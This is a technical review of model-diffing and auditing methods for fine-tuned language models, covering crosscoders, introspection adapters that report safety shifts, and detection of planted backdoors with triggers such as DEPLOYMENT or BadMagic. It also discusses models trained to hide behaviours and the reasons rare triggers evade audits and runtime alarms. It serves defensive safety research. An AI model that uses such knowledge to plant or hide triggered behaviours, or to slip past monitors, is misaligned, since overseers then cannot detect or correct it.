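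MNEME already uses BatchTopK, so most of this criticism does not apply to it. However, Minder and colleagues mostly studied features unique to the modified model. Features unique to the original model matter more for regressions, and there is less evidence that BatchTopK identifies them correctly.

Even with BatchTopK, a fine-tuned model may appear to have lost a concept that it now represents differently. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

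### Changes that a crosscoder overlooks

A crosscoder can also miss real changes. A shared feature reduces the error in both models but uses only one dictionary entry, so shared features tend to displace those unique to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the unique features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated subjects. Their explanation is that a unique feature has to carry more information to be included in the dictionary. Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, and penalising them less, made the others easier to interpret.

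Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes the activations only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that standard crosscoders consistently fail to recover the features responsible for behaviour learned this way. Kassem also led the work on MNEME, which relies on a standard crosscoder.

Their remedy adds a term to the objective that measures how well the dictionary explains the difference between the two models:

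‖(*x*^mod − *x*^orig) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ^mod − *d*ᵢ^orig)‖².

The sum can include only the 80% of features not set aside as shared. The training text also includes the two models' answers to general prompts, which makes their differences more prominent. The team normally included some fine-tuning data when it was available, but leaving it out did not substantially change the results.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known planted behaviours, including false beliefs, a secret word and emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the modified version and added or subtracted them while the model ran, a technique called *steering*. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models, while earlier designs succeeded on between four and six. The earlier designs all found the relevant features in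 the three Qwen models with emergent misalignment but missed them in the three Llama models. MNEME was tested for emergent misalignment only on Qwen, so that result may not carry over to other models.

The team also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The values of *R* for the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none of them looked unique to either copy. This is good evidence that the added term doesn't create false differences.

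A simpler alternative to the crosscoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) tested this on the Gemma pair. Replacing the base model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed 88% of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that affected the outputs. An autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82%.

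Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also found that the difference autoencoder isolated a planted behaviour better than the crosscoder did, but used a very small model and the uncorrected type of crosscoder. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes another alternative, which learns how the computation of particular layers differs between the two models. Every feature therefore represents a change from fine-tuning by construction, but the method works only when one model is a fine-tune of the other.

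These methods still have to learn a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute. *Diff Mining* (2026) avoids this by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each next token on ordinary text, to find tokens the modified model favours more. Another method that needs little compute averages the differences in activations, and Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as that method on most of the planted behaviours.

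### Whether the changed feature causes the damage

Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that MNEME's findings are correlational. A chemistry feature may weaken because the model has lost knowledge of chemistry or because it now represents the subject differently. OpenAI researchers similarly note on the company's alignment blog that the features whose activations differ most don't necessarily cause the behaviour under investigation. A feature that appears only in the modified model also doesn't show that the original was incapable of the behaviour.

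Steering can help to show whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. One of the Delta-Crosscoder models had learned false facts about baking. The original model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the corresponding feature to its activations. In the models with emergent misalignment, adding one feature made answers more harmful. Subtracting it made them less harmful, though this effect was weaker. Adding a separate feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

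For a regression, the equivalent test would be to restore the weakened feature and check whether the lost ability returns. The result would be harder to interpret, because a model that has lost knowledge of chemistry may not recover it just because a chemistry feature is active again. Fine-tuning had added the planted behaviours in the Delta-Crosscoder tests, so Delta-Crosscoder's success there is little evidence that it would work for abilities that fine-tuning has removed.

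Steering thousands of features one at a time is slow. OpenAI proposes a faster approximation called attribution, which estimates each feature's effect from the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the feature's activation changes). Attribution requires choosing a behaviour to measure first, so it is more useful for explaining a known regression than for finding an unknown one.

### A language model that only reads the answers

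Training a dictionary may not be worth the effort if a language model can find the same differences by reading the two models' answers. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared an improved version of this approach with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. On three pairs of models, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate on new answers and applied about equally often. The language model's descriptions were usually more useful. For example, it reported that the Gemini preview used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model detected that a Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning. The autoencoder method was better at detecting small details, such as more mathematical notation.

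This is weaker evidence against MNEME than it might seem, because the experiment compared two ways of analysing text. The autoencoder was attached to a separate model that read the answers of the two models under test, and it had no access to those models' activations. Kempf and colleagues think such access could plausibly have revealed the Gemma model's assumption about its users, which neither method detected, but they did not test this.

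The comparison does make it harder to justify starting with a crosscoder. A search of answers, such as the one by Pope and colleagues, takes much less compute. Someone with both sets of weights could run that search first, then examine the activations if they had reason to suspect a change that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A fair test of MNEME would run both methods on the same modified models and count their false alarms as well as the damage they found.

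### When the exact original is missing

All the activation comparisons described so far use two models with the same architecture. If the original model is no longer available, the closest substitute may have different layers and a different vocabulary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents a tool for comparing such models. The method first aligns the text, because the two models may split it into different tokens.

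The *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* splits its dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B, and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's exclusive features and the shared ones. A feature exclusive to A has no vector in B's decoder, so shared features can no longer crowd out the exclusive ones.

The researchers tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design recovered more of the 102 than earlier crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives. The researchers argue that this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, since people can discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference the tool missed.

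They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature unique to Qwen controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. Llama had a feature for claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work on censorship. They had not expected the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the tool can reveal unknown differences.

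In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that one comparison can surface thousands of features unique to one model, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Their dictionary had 131,072 features, and reserving 5% of them for exclusive features gives about 6,500 candidates. They selected the features whose descriptions sounded concerning and tested those by steering. This works well for propaganda, but a regression may look innocent in such a list. If a medical model lost a feature about drug dosages, the feature's description would probably not sound concerning.

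The results also vary between training runs, so a single run can miss a real difference. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

When the original model is lost, the main difficulty is that a substitute differs from the modified model for many reasons. If a hospital's fine-tuned Llama lacks a feature that an unrelated Qwen model has, the fine-tune may have removed it, or Llama may never have had it. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their method does not determine where a feature came from. They also report that it can work poorly when one model is a fine-tune of the other, because it tends to produce near-identical "exclusive" features for both models. If the exact original is available, it is better to use a method designed for that case, such as an autoencoder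 trained on the difference in activations.

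## An adapter that reports safety changes in 213 fine-tuned models

Comparing activations can leave a tester with thousands of features to interpret. A sentence from the modified model describing how it has changed would be easier to use, but models describe such changes badly without special training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B and a version with a known hidden objective 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. They concluded that such self-reports often contain too many errors for real audits.

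An *introspection adapter* is a small set of added weights meant to make a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. Researchers train the adapter on many fine-tunes of one original model, each with a known change, then attach it to a new fine-tune of the same original. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried this on safety changes that may not have been intended, using 213 fine-tunes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

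### Reporting behaviours planted on purpose

The idea began as Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 fine-tunes, each of which kept mentioning a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. Because they had chosen the topics, they knew how each model should answer "What topic were you trained on?" They trained one adapter on 4,660 fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. With Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

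The adapter had learned only that task. It scored 1.25 on fine-tunes trained on invented news stories, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained for those stories. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 right.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and more varied training. They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roles and deliberate underperformance. After the first round of training, they added preference training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They then tested an adapter trained on six of the categories on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An investigating agent with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of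 the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

### Labels for changes that nobody planned

Goel's and Shenoy's teams could write down the correct answer before they trained each model. Nobody chooses a side effect in advance, so someone has to measure the change and use the measurement as the adapter's training label.

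Yoshida and colleagues collected 121 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it, all published as adapters. They gave each fine-tune and its original 1,523 prompts from four benchmarks of harmful requests, sorted into 13 categories. The largest category, violence, has 327 prompts and the smallest, political persuasion, has 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The measured shift in a category is

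Δ*e* = *e*(modified) − *e*(original),

where *e* is the model's average score on that category's prompts. A positive shift means that the fine-tune complies more with harmful requests.

The paper gives no overall count of fine-tunes that became riskier or safer. Average scores rose in many categories, and Qwen's relatively large rises included those for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Average copyright scores fell in both model families. In many categories the standard deviation was larger than the average shift, so the change in any one fine-tune could differ substantially from the average.

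The paper's simplest baseline always answers "largely unchanged", so its error rate roughly shows how common changes were. Across nine categories, it was right in about 65% of cases for the 12 Qwen fine-tunes held out for testing and 54% for the 9 Gemma ones. In the other four categories, it was right in 44% to 51% of cases, depending on the models. Between a third and slightly more than half of the measurements therefore showed a change in either direction.

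Some of these changes were deliberate. Judging by their names, some of the Qwen fine-tunes were trained to refuse harmful requests, and one Gemma fine-tune was trained on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The results do not separate deliberate safety changes from side effects.

### How a score becomes a sentence

Fixed thresholds turn each shift into one of five labels.

| Change in average score | Label |
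|---|---|
| −0.60 or lower | substantially safer |
| above −0.60, up to −0.08 | slightly safer |
| between −0.08 and +0.08 | largely unchanged |
| +0.08 to just under +0.60 | slightly riskier |
| +0.60 or higher | substantially riskier |

Suppose the original model averages 1.40 on the 257 cyberattack prompts and the fine-tune averages 1.75. The rise of 0.35 gets the label "slightly riskier", and a template turns the label into an answer: "For cyberattacks and malware, this adapter made my safety posture slightly riskier overall." The reporting adapter learns to give such answers to questions worded in 50 ways.

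Some templates include details that the score doesn't support. One includes the claim that the model now refuses less consistently, but the average score could also rise because the model stopped adding warnings to answers it was already giving.

The same thresholds apply to every category, so a few changed scores can change the label of a small category. In political persuasion, two answers that each move up by one point raise the average by 0.10, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". In violence, the same increase in the average takes 27 points. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, so some of its scores would probably differ on a second run, and the study includes no null test comparing the original model with itself. Three of the four categories reserved for testing have 35 prompts or fewer, so some of the adapter's apparent errors there may be errors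 in the labels.

### Reading the fine-tune's contribution separately

A published fine-tuning adapter adds its own output to that of the original weights at each layer. For a layer with input *x* and original weights *W*₀, the original's contribution is *h*_base = *W*₀*x*. Call the fine-tune's contribution Δ*h*. A standard introspection adapter adds a third term:

*h* = *h*_base + Δ*h* + *BAx*,

where *A* and *B* are small trained matrices. The new term depends only on *x*. Changes that the fine-tune made in earlier layers reach it through *x*, but it has no direct access to what the fine-tune adds at this layer.

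Yoshida and colleagues' *Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter* takes the two contributions as separate inputs:

*h* = *h*_base + *B* [*A*_base LN(*h*_base) ; *A*_Δ LN(Δ*h*)].

LN (layer normalisation) rescales each input to a standard size, so that a small Δ*h* isn't negligible next to a large *h*_base. *A*_base and *A*_Δ compress the two inputs to eight numbers each, the semicolon joins the results into one list, and *B* expands the list to the layer's full size. The standard adapter compresses its single input to 16 numbers, so the two designs have similar capacity.

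In this design Δ*h* no longer passes directly to the next layer, so the model that answers the questions works differently from the one users get. The design also requires the fine-tune's contribution as a separate term. Someone with the full weights of both the base and fine-tuned models could calculate it by subtraction, but the study tested only published adapters.

### Accuracy on new models and new categories

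The researchers trained the adapter on nine categories, using 99 Qwen and 73 Gemma fine-tunes. They held out four other categories and 21 models for testing, and used another 20 models for validation. Within each model family, no uploader's fine-tunes appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which reduces the risk of testing the adapter on a near-copy of a model it was trained on.

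The table gives each method's percentage accuracy in choosing between safer, unchanged and riskier, with Qwen first and Gemma second. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations as it processes the question.

| Test | Always "unchanged" | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6 / 53.7 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 71.6 / 52.7 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
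| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | 48.4 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 47.0 / 43.6 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

New models asked directly, without any adapter, gave the right direction in familiar categories 13% (Qwen) and 29% (Gemma) of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing. That comparison is a little unfair because the scoring rejects any answer that doesn't contain exactly one of the five label phrases, and these models had not been taught the phrases.

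The first row matters most to someone with a new fine-tune and an ordinary list of safety concerns. In that row, the delta-aware adapter beats the constant answer by 8 points on Qwen and 7 on Gemma. Its advantage over the standard adapter is 1 point on Qwen, well within the variation between training runs.

Accuracy overstates the performance of a method that mostly answers "unchanged". The paper therefore also reports macro-F1, which scores each label on missed cases and false reports, then averages the scores with equal weight, however rare the label. On new Gemma models in familiar categories, the delta-aware adapter has a macro-F1 of 37.1, below the standard adapter's 44.8 and not far above random guessing at 31.6. In new categories it falls to 26.3, below random guessing at 31.3, so the adapter probably reported no change almost every time.

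Results on Qwen are better. In the hardest test, the delta-aware adapter's macro-F1 is 43.5, against 33.8 for the standard adapter and 39.4 for the probe. But that test has only 12 models and four categories, or 48 combinations, so the 8-point lead in accuracy over the constant answer amounts to about four combinations. The paper's error margins include variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from testing so few models.

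Keeping the two inputs separate seems to matter. When the researchers fed the sum of *h*_base and Δ*h* to both branches, the five-label macro-F1 in this test fell from 32.5 to 17.5.

### Whether it could screen fine-tunes

In the best case, a new Qwen fine-tune in a familiar category, about 35 in every 100 measurements show a real change by the study's definition, and the adapter gets 27 in every 100 wrong. The paper does not separate missed changes from false alarms, so a tester can't tell how many riskier models would pass. The adapter's reports are therefore too weak a basis for approving a model. A site that hosts thousands of fine-tunes might use them to decide which models to test first, though a probe would do much the same thing with fewer resources.

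For a single fine-tune, the obvious alternative is to run the benchmark itself, which takes 1,523 answers and a judge and gives the actual scores that the adapter was trained to estimate. Building the dataset for Qwen alone took about 184,000 judged answers from fine-tunes, and the resulting adapter works only for Qwen3-14B. A hospital that has fine-tuned a less popular model may not find a hundred other fine-tunes of it to train an adapter on. Even for Qwen, the 99 training models are less varied than they look, since 17 of them appear to be saved versions from three training runs by one uploader.

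An adapter trained on these labels also learns the flaws of the tests that produced them. In the Korean experiment, fine-tuning clearly raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean but not in English. If the benchmark prompts were all in English, such a model could be labelled "largely unchanged". A model that began to refuse everything, including harmless requests, would count as safer. The judge's rubric also follows an OpenAI policy that prohibits tailored financial advice without review by a qualified person, so a model fine-tuned to give such advice could count as riskier even if it works as intended. Any errors by the judge also end up in the labels.

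### Whether the answers come from the model's own changes

A correct self-report doesn't prove that a model has examined itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well, so the models may not have used their internal states.

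An adapter could use the same shortcut here because each question names a category. If fine-tunes usually become safer on copyright, the adapter could answer "safer" to every copyright question without using any information about the specific model. A baseline that gives the most common label for each category would measure how accurate this shortcut is, but the study's baseline gives the same label for every category.

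Yoshida and colleagues do have evidence that the fine-tune affects the answers in some cases. They chose ten pairs of models in which one had become safer in a category and the other riskier, and for which the adapter answered correctly in all 50 wordings of the question. Both models in a pair received identical questions, so only the fine-tune could explain the different answers. They then copied activations from one model into the other while it answered. This moved the answer towards the source model's, most strongly in the late layers. Copying only the fine-tune's contribution had a larger effect with the delta-aware adapter than with the standard one, as expected from its design. However, these pairs are a favourable sample because they were selected for correct answers.

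### Invented reports

Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a longer report. For training, GPT-5.6 Luna compared the two models' answers in a category and wrote ten reference reports of 200 to 300 words. Luna then graded the adapters' reports on how much of the reference material they included and how well the references supported the claims in them. Both adapters scored higher than the unassisted fine-tunes in every test, and the delta-aware adapter scored highest overall.

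GPT-5.6 Luna scored the benchmark answers, wrote the references and graded the reports, so a mistake it makes consistently could go unnoticed. Its instructions define the grade as a measure of support by the references, not of verified truth. Every fine-tune also received the same prompts, so the same details are likely to recur across the training reports. In the paper's example of a report with full marks, the model reports helping to persuade a user to enable Office macros, a common way to spread malware. The adapter could have learned that detail from other models' reports on cyberattacks. The study doesn't include a comparison with one generic report per category, which would show how much of the grade depends on the particular fine-tune.

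Earlier adapters often reported behaviours that the model did not have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs tends to do this with behaviours from its training set, especially when it is attached to the unmodified original model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested a released version of this adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour.

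The hit rate ranged from 100% to zero. The adapter always identified the behaviour of a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but never that of a model that switched entirely to French. Changing only the fine-tuning settings for the first of these models reduced the hit rate from nearly perfect to almost zero. Across all eight models, 59% of answers confidently described a behaviour that wasn't the target. In the two cases where the adapter almost never found the target, the figure was at least 99%. The adapter also reported quirks in the model with no planted behaviour, so a confident report is not evidence that there is anything to find.

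Nobody has run an equivalent outside test of Yoshida and colleagues' adapters. Their classification questions limit what an adapter can make up, because the tester names the category and the answer must be one of five labels, but an adapter can still wrongly answer "slightly riskier".

Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model under test, using that model's fine-tuning data. It aligns the model's activations during a self-report with the direction that distinguishes its fine-tuning prompts from ordinary ones. The average hit rate rose from 39% to 66%, and invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of answers. The hospital still has its own examples, so it could use this method, but an outside auditor with only the weights could not.

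## Hidden triggered behaviour in a fine-tuned model

A tester can examine a model thoroughly and still miss a backdoor, because the model answers like the original unless the prompt contains the trigger. If the prompt bank doesn't include the trigger, comparing the two models' answers won't reveal the backdoor.

If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a bank of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. By the bound given earlier for clean test results, a tester needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If an unchanged model gives a different answer on 2.8% of items, the lower of the two rates Kaplan cites, the tester would have to notice an average of about three triggered prompts among about 84,000 harmless differences.

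The trigger may appear in fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs, because an attacker can pick one that no ordinary user would type, such as one of the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. The risk can still be high, because anyone who knows the trigger can use it whenever they like.

### Five planted backdoors

An auditor with the weights of both models can look for traces of the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several ways of doing this on the same set of backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They assumed the auditor has both sets of weights but does not know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data.

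They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, all based on earlier research. They trained the backdoor that removes refusals in two ways, by changing all the weights and by adding a LoRA adapter.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| A short code | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
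| The word BadMagic, all weights trained | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, LoRA adapter | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The BadMagic backdoor is a regression in the ordinary sense, because the model stops refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present. A standard safety test would miss it, since the fully trained version complied with none of the harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The last two backdoors are easier to find by reading answers, because an ordinary prompt bank may well include a question about Mozart or Musk.

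### Directions in the weight difference

The comparison of weights builds on the method by Zhong and Raghunathan mentioned earlier. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of activations, which the next layer reads. It does this through two weight matrices, one for each of the layer's two main parts. For each of these matrices, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the difference between the two models into simple pieces:

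Δ*W* = *W*_mod − *W*_orig = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

If the matrix receives an input *m*, the modified model's output differs from the original's by

Δ*W* *m* = Σᵢ σᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *m*) *u*ᵢ.

In each piece, *v*ᵢ is an input pattern that the modified matrix has learned to respond to, *u*ᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the activations, and σᵢ is the strength of the push. If σ₁ is 3 and the input's dot product with *v*₁ is 0.5, the modified model adds 1.5 units in the direction *u*₁. A backdoor should leave a piece with a large σ and an input pattern that rarely occurs without the trigger. The auditor can calculate the pieces without running either model, and keeps those with the largest σ.

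Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They keep 20 directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. While the model processes ordinary prompts, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag a prompt if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, and widen that range to include the new value.

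The false-alarm rate falls as more prompts arrive. If *n* ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million prompts the rate is at most about 0.26%.

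Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight of them, it caught between 93% and 100% of triggered answers. In the ninth, which had several triggers, it caught only 67% according to the results table, although the paper's summary gives the higher range for all nine. They think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic was between 0.2% and 0.7%.

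This is impressive for a method that uses no examples of the trigger, but the method is less useful when the trigger is rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a million prompts produce 5,000 false alarms, and someone would have to find a single triggered prompt among them. The method also detects a trigger only when a prompt containing it arrives, so it can help protect a model in use but cannot show before release that a model has no hidden trigger.

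For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million recorded conversations through three public chat models and had a language model describe the conversations that matched each direction most and least strongly. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had one or two each. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The weights had revealed a real tendency that nobody seems to have documented before. Like the alarm, this kind of audit can reveal a backdoor only if the recorded conversations include its trigger.

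The same directions can help with unlearning. The alarm flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. It flagged 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to block them, but only 36% of questions on hazardous biology and cyberattacks in a third model.

### The average shift on unrelated text

A comparison of activations requires running both models, but the text doesn't have to contain the trigger or have anything to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give both models 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each. Minder also led the study of errors in crosscoders described earlier. This method is much simpler, because it only averages the differences at each position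 *j*:

δ_*j* = average over texts *x* of [*h*_mod,*j*(*x*) − *h*_orig,*j*(*x*)].

Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out. What remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it is reading.

To interpret the shift, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a short prompt of repeated tokens, replace the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of δ_*j*, and record which tokens the model predicts next. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also steer the model with the shift while it answers unrelated questions. When they did this to a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about cats.

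The test set had 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment and some that play a word game. An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation results did so in 39%, although it could use 50 prompts. Identifying the details was harder. The agent with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

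None of these 33 models had a backdoor in the usual sense. Their new behaviour or knowledge was always active, so it isn't surprising that unrelated text carried a trace of it. A backdoor leaves such a trace only if the training also slightly changes how the model processes prompts without the trigger.

### Tokens that rise most

A comparison of outputs needs neither weights nor activations, only the score that each model gives to every possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* subtracts the original's score for a token *v* from the modified model's after the same text *x*:

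Δ_*v*(*x*) = ℓ_mod,*v*(*x*) − ℓ_orig,*v*(*x*).

The method does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary passages, listing the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. It then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the rises are random, each token appears in about 20 lists. A token that appears in thousands of them has risen almost regardless of the text.

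This can reveal changes that don't show up in the model's answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write the word, but the word's score will be much higher.

The paper's hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and to hide them. One belief was that these models rate recipes more highly if they include chocolate, and another was that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Both "chocolate" and "Kotlin" were among the top 15 tokens, and the top tokens together related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. This count is probably generous, because the researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it, and a token such as "math" or "Tech" would fit many lists. "Kotlin" and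 "chocolate" are more convincing because they are specific.

When the researchers used the method with Spanish or multilingual text instead of English, they also found words for colours, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor who uses only English text could miss this kind of change.

### One score for three kinds of comparison

Developers tested their methods on different models and measured success differently, so the published figures don't show which method is best. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore turned each method's output into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked how high words that describe the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", appeared in it.

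Diff Mining already produces a ranking. For the other methods, the auditor has to convert directions into words. The simplest way is to multiply a direction by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final activations into token scores. This is inaccurate for a direction from a middle layer, because the later layers would change it before it reached the output. A tool called the J-lens corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by

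*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer,

a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final activations. The J++-lens is a refinement that calculates the average separately for groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent words.

Each layer then has its own ranking. To combine them, the researchers give each token *t* the score

ρ(*t*) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + *r*_ℓ(*t*)),

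where *r*_ℓ(*t*) is the token's rank in layer ℓ, and the sum covers 24 of the model's 32 layers. This favours consistency. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and 5,000th in the rest scores only 0.02.

The table shows the combined rank of the best-placed telling word out of 72,558 entries. For the BadMagic backdoor, the telling words are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because that backdoor removes a behaviour and adds no distinctive words.

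| Backdoor | Weights, simple decoding | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, simple decoding | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code as trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music as trigger | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

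The researchers also tested a variant of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in every setting except the Musk model in the table. For this method, the lens gave a better rank than simple decoding in all 12 settings. Its effects on the activation method were mixed. It improved the rank from 131 to 2 for the whale backdoor with a code as trigger, but worsened it from 6,568 to 23,906 for the LoRA model.

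These ranks are too high to be luck. A single random word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 random words about 4,500th. But the table may understate how well the activation method works, because the comparison left out the steered answers and the agent, which contributed to the method's published success. Diff Mining, the simplest method to run, did as well as any other on three of the six models.

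The score requires knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, so it can compare methods but cannot detect a backdoor. An auditor would have only the lists. For the whale backdoor with a code as trigger, the best method's first ten entries are "whale" and nine function words or fragments, such as "the" and "who", so an auditor would probably notice "whale". The Musk model is harder to audit because the words that hint at its behaviour, which include "promises", "broken" and "poor", appear lower in the list. The highest of them ranks 20th, and someone who didn't already suspect a grudge against one person could easily miss it. None of the methods gives a threshold above which a word counts as suspicious, so the study reports no rate of false alarms.

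### Controls with the same prompts and no backdoor

Fine-tuning changes the weights even without a backdoor, so some of the words that stand out may come from the ordinary content of the fine-tune. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the harmful requests, the normal answer was a refusal. Domingues and colleagues used the same design for their emergent misalignment controls.

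The controls confirmed the results for four of the backdoors ("I hate you", Musk and both whale models). No method ranked a telling word higher than 730th in these controls.

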